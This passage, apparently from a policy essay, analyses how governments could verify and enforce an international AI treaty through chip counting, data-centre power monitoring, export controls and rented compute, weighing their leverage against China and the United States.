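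The concentration of suppliers may not last. Ansari warns that governments can use it for about as long as it takes to develop the meters and build them into enough chips. If China can make enough good chips before that work is done, a treaty would need Chinese factories to install the meters as well.

A cluster of 29,000 H100s, including servers and cooling, draws roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A country can't easily hide that much power use, whereas the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. But inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and nobody has published how often they would get it wrong. In a country with hundreds of large data centres, they could find the buildings much more easily than they could work out what each one is used for.

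Counting chips works better than tracking money, because dollars are interchangeable. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's record of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing processors are the main evidence in that case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a central registry of who owns AI chips and where they are, which would let inspectors make such comparisons everywhere.

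Delay can stay useful for longer with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once a country has built its first few bombs, it has most of the deterrent it wanted, and the benefit of having delayed it is largely over. AI developers keep improving their systems, so a seven-month lag can last as long as its causes do. Leading companies could use those months to test new systems before anyone else has them, or governments could use them to negotiate. If the companies use the time only to train their next model sooner, the delay helps them against their rivals but does not make AI safer.

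### Slowing a rival and enforcing a treaty

Governments can slow a rival just by leaving it with less compute than it would otherwise have, but to enforce a treaty they have to make compliance the better choice. The model used for nuclear sanctions applies here too, with C as the value of access to chips and q as the chance of losing that access even after complying.

The American controls on China have a very high q. China can't get Blackwell chips by adopting any particular AI rule, and the conditions for H200 sales concerned American supply, the screening of buyers and security tests. The controls can slow China without giving it any reason to accept limits. To enforce AI rules with them, the United States would have to promise China better chips in return for compliance, and Congress is about to make that promise harder.

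Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that C is falling as well. A government that leaves 600,000 chips in Hong Kong by choice won't much fear losing the next shipment. The threat should work better on countries that depend on imported chips and have no chip industry. Miller found the same selection effect for nuclear sanctions, and it means that compute-based enforcement would be weakest against the states most able to build dangerous systems.

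That group includes the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips and chipmaking machines from it, but both rely on it for their security. A treaty whose only penalty was denying chips would therefore bind almost every country except the United States, which has the most compute.

An embargo on new chips also takes effect more slowly than a financial cutoff. A bank can close an account in a day, but a country under a chip embargo keeps all the chips it already has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. A state that had a million H100-equivalents when it left a treaty could still carry out three training runs of 10²⁷ operations at once. To address this, the draft treaty on superintelligence would let its executive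 council limit how many chips the world makes each year.

Renting compute to a country's companies is another way to gain leverage over it, because foreign data centres could cut them off within hours, as banks can with a customer. Rented compute would be the best source of leverage for holding China to an agreement, although it is a gap in controls meant to slow China. The BIS rule of November 2026 closes that gap and so removes the leverage. China might not have accepted such dependence for long anyway, because the hosts could also cut it off over Taiwan or a trade dispute.
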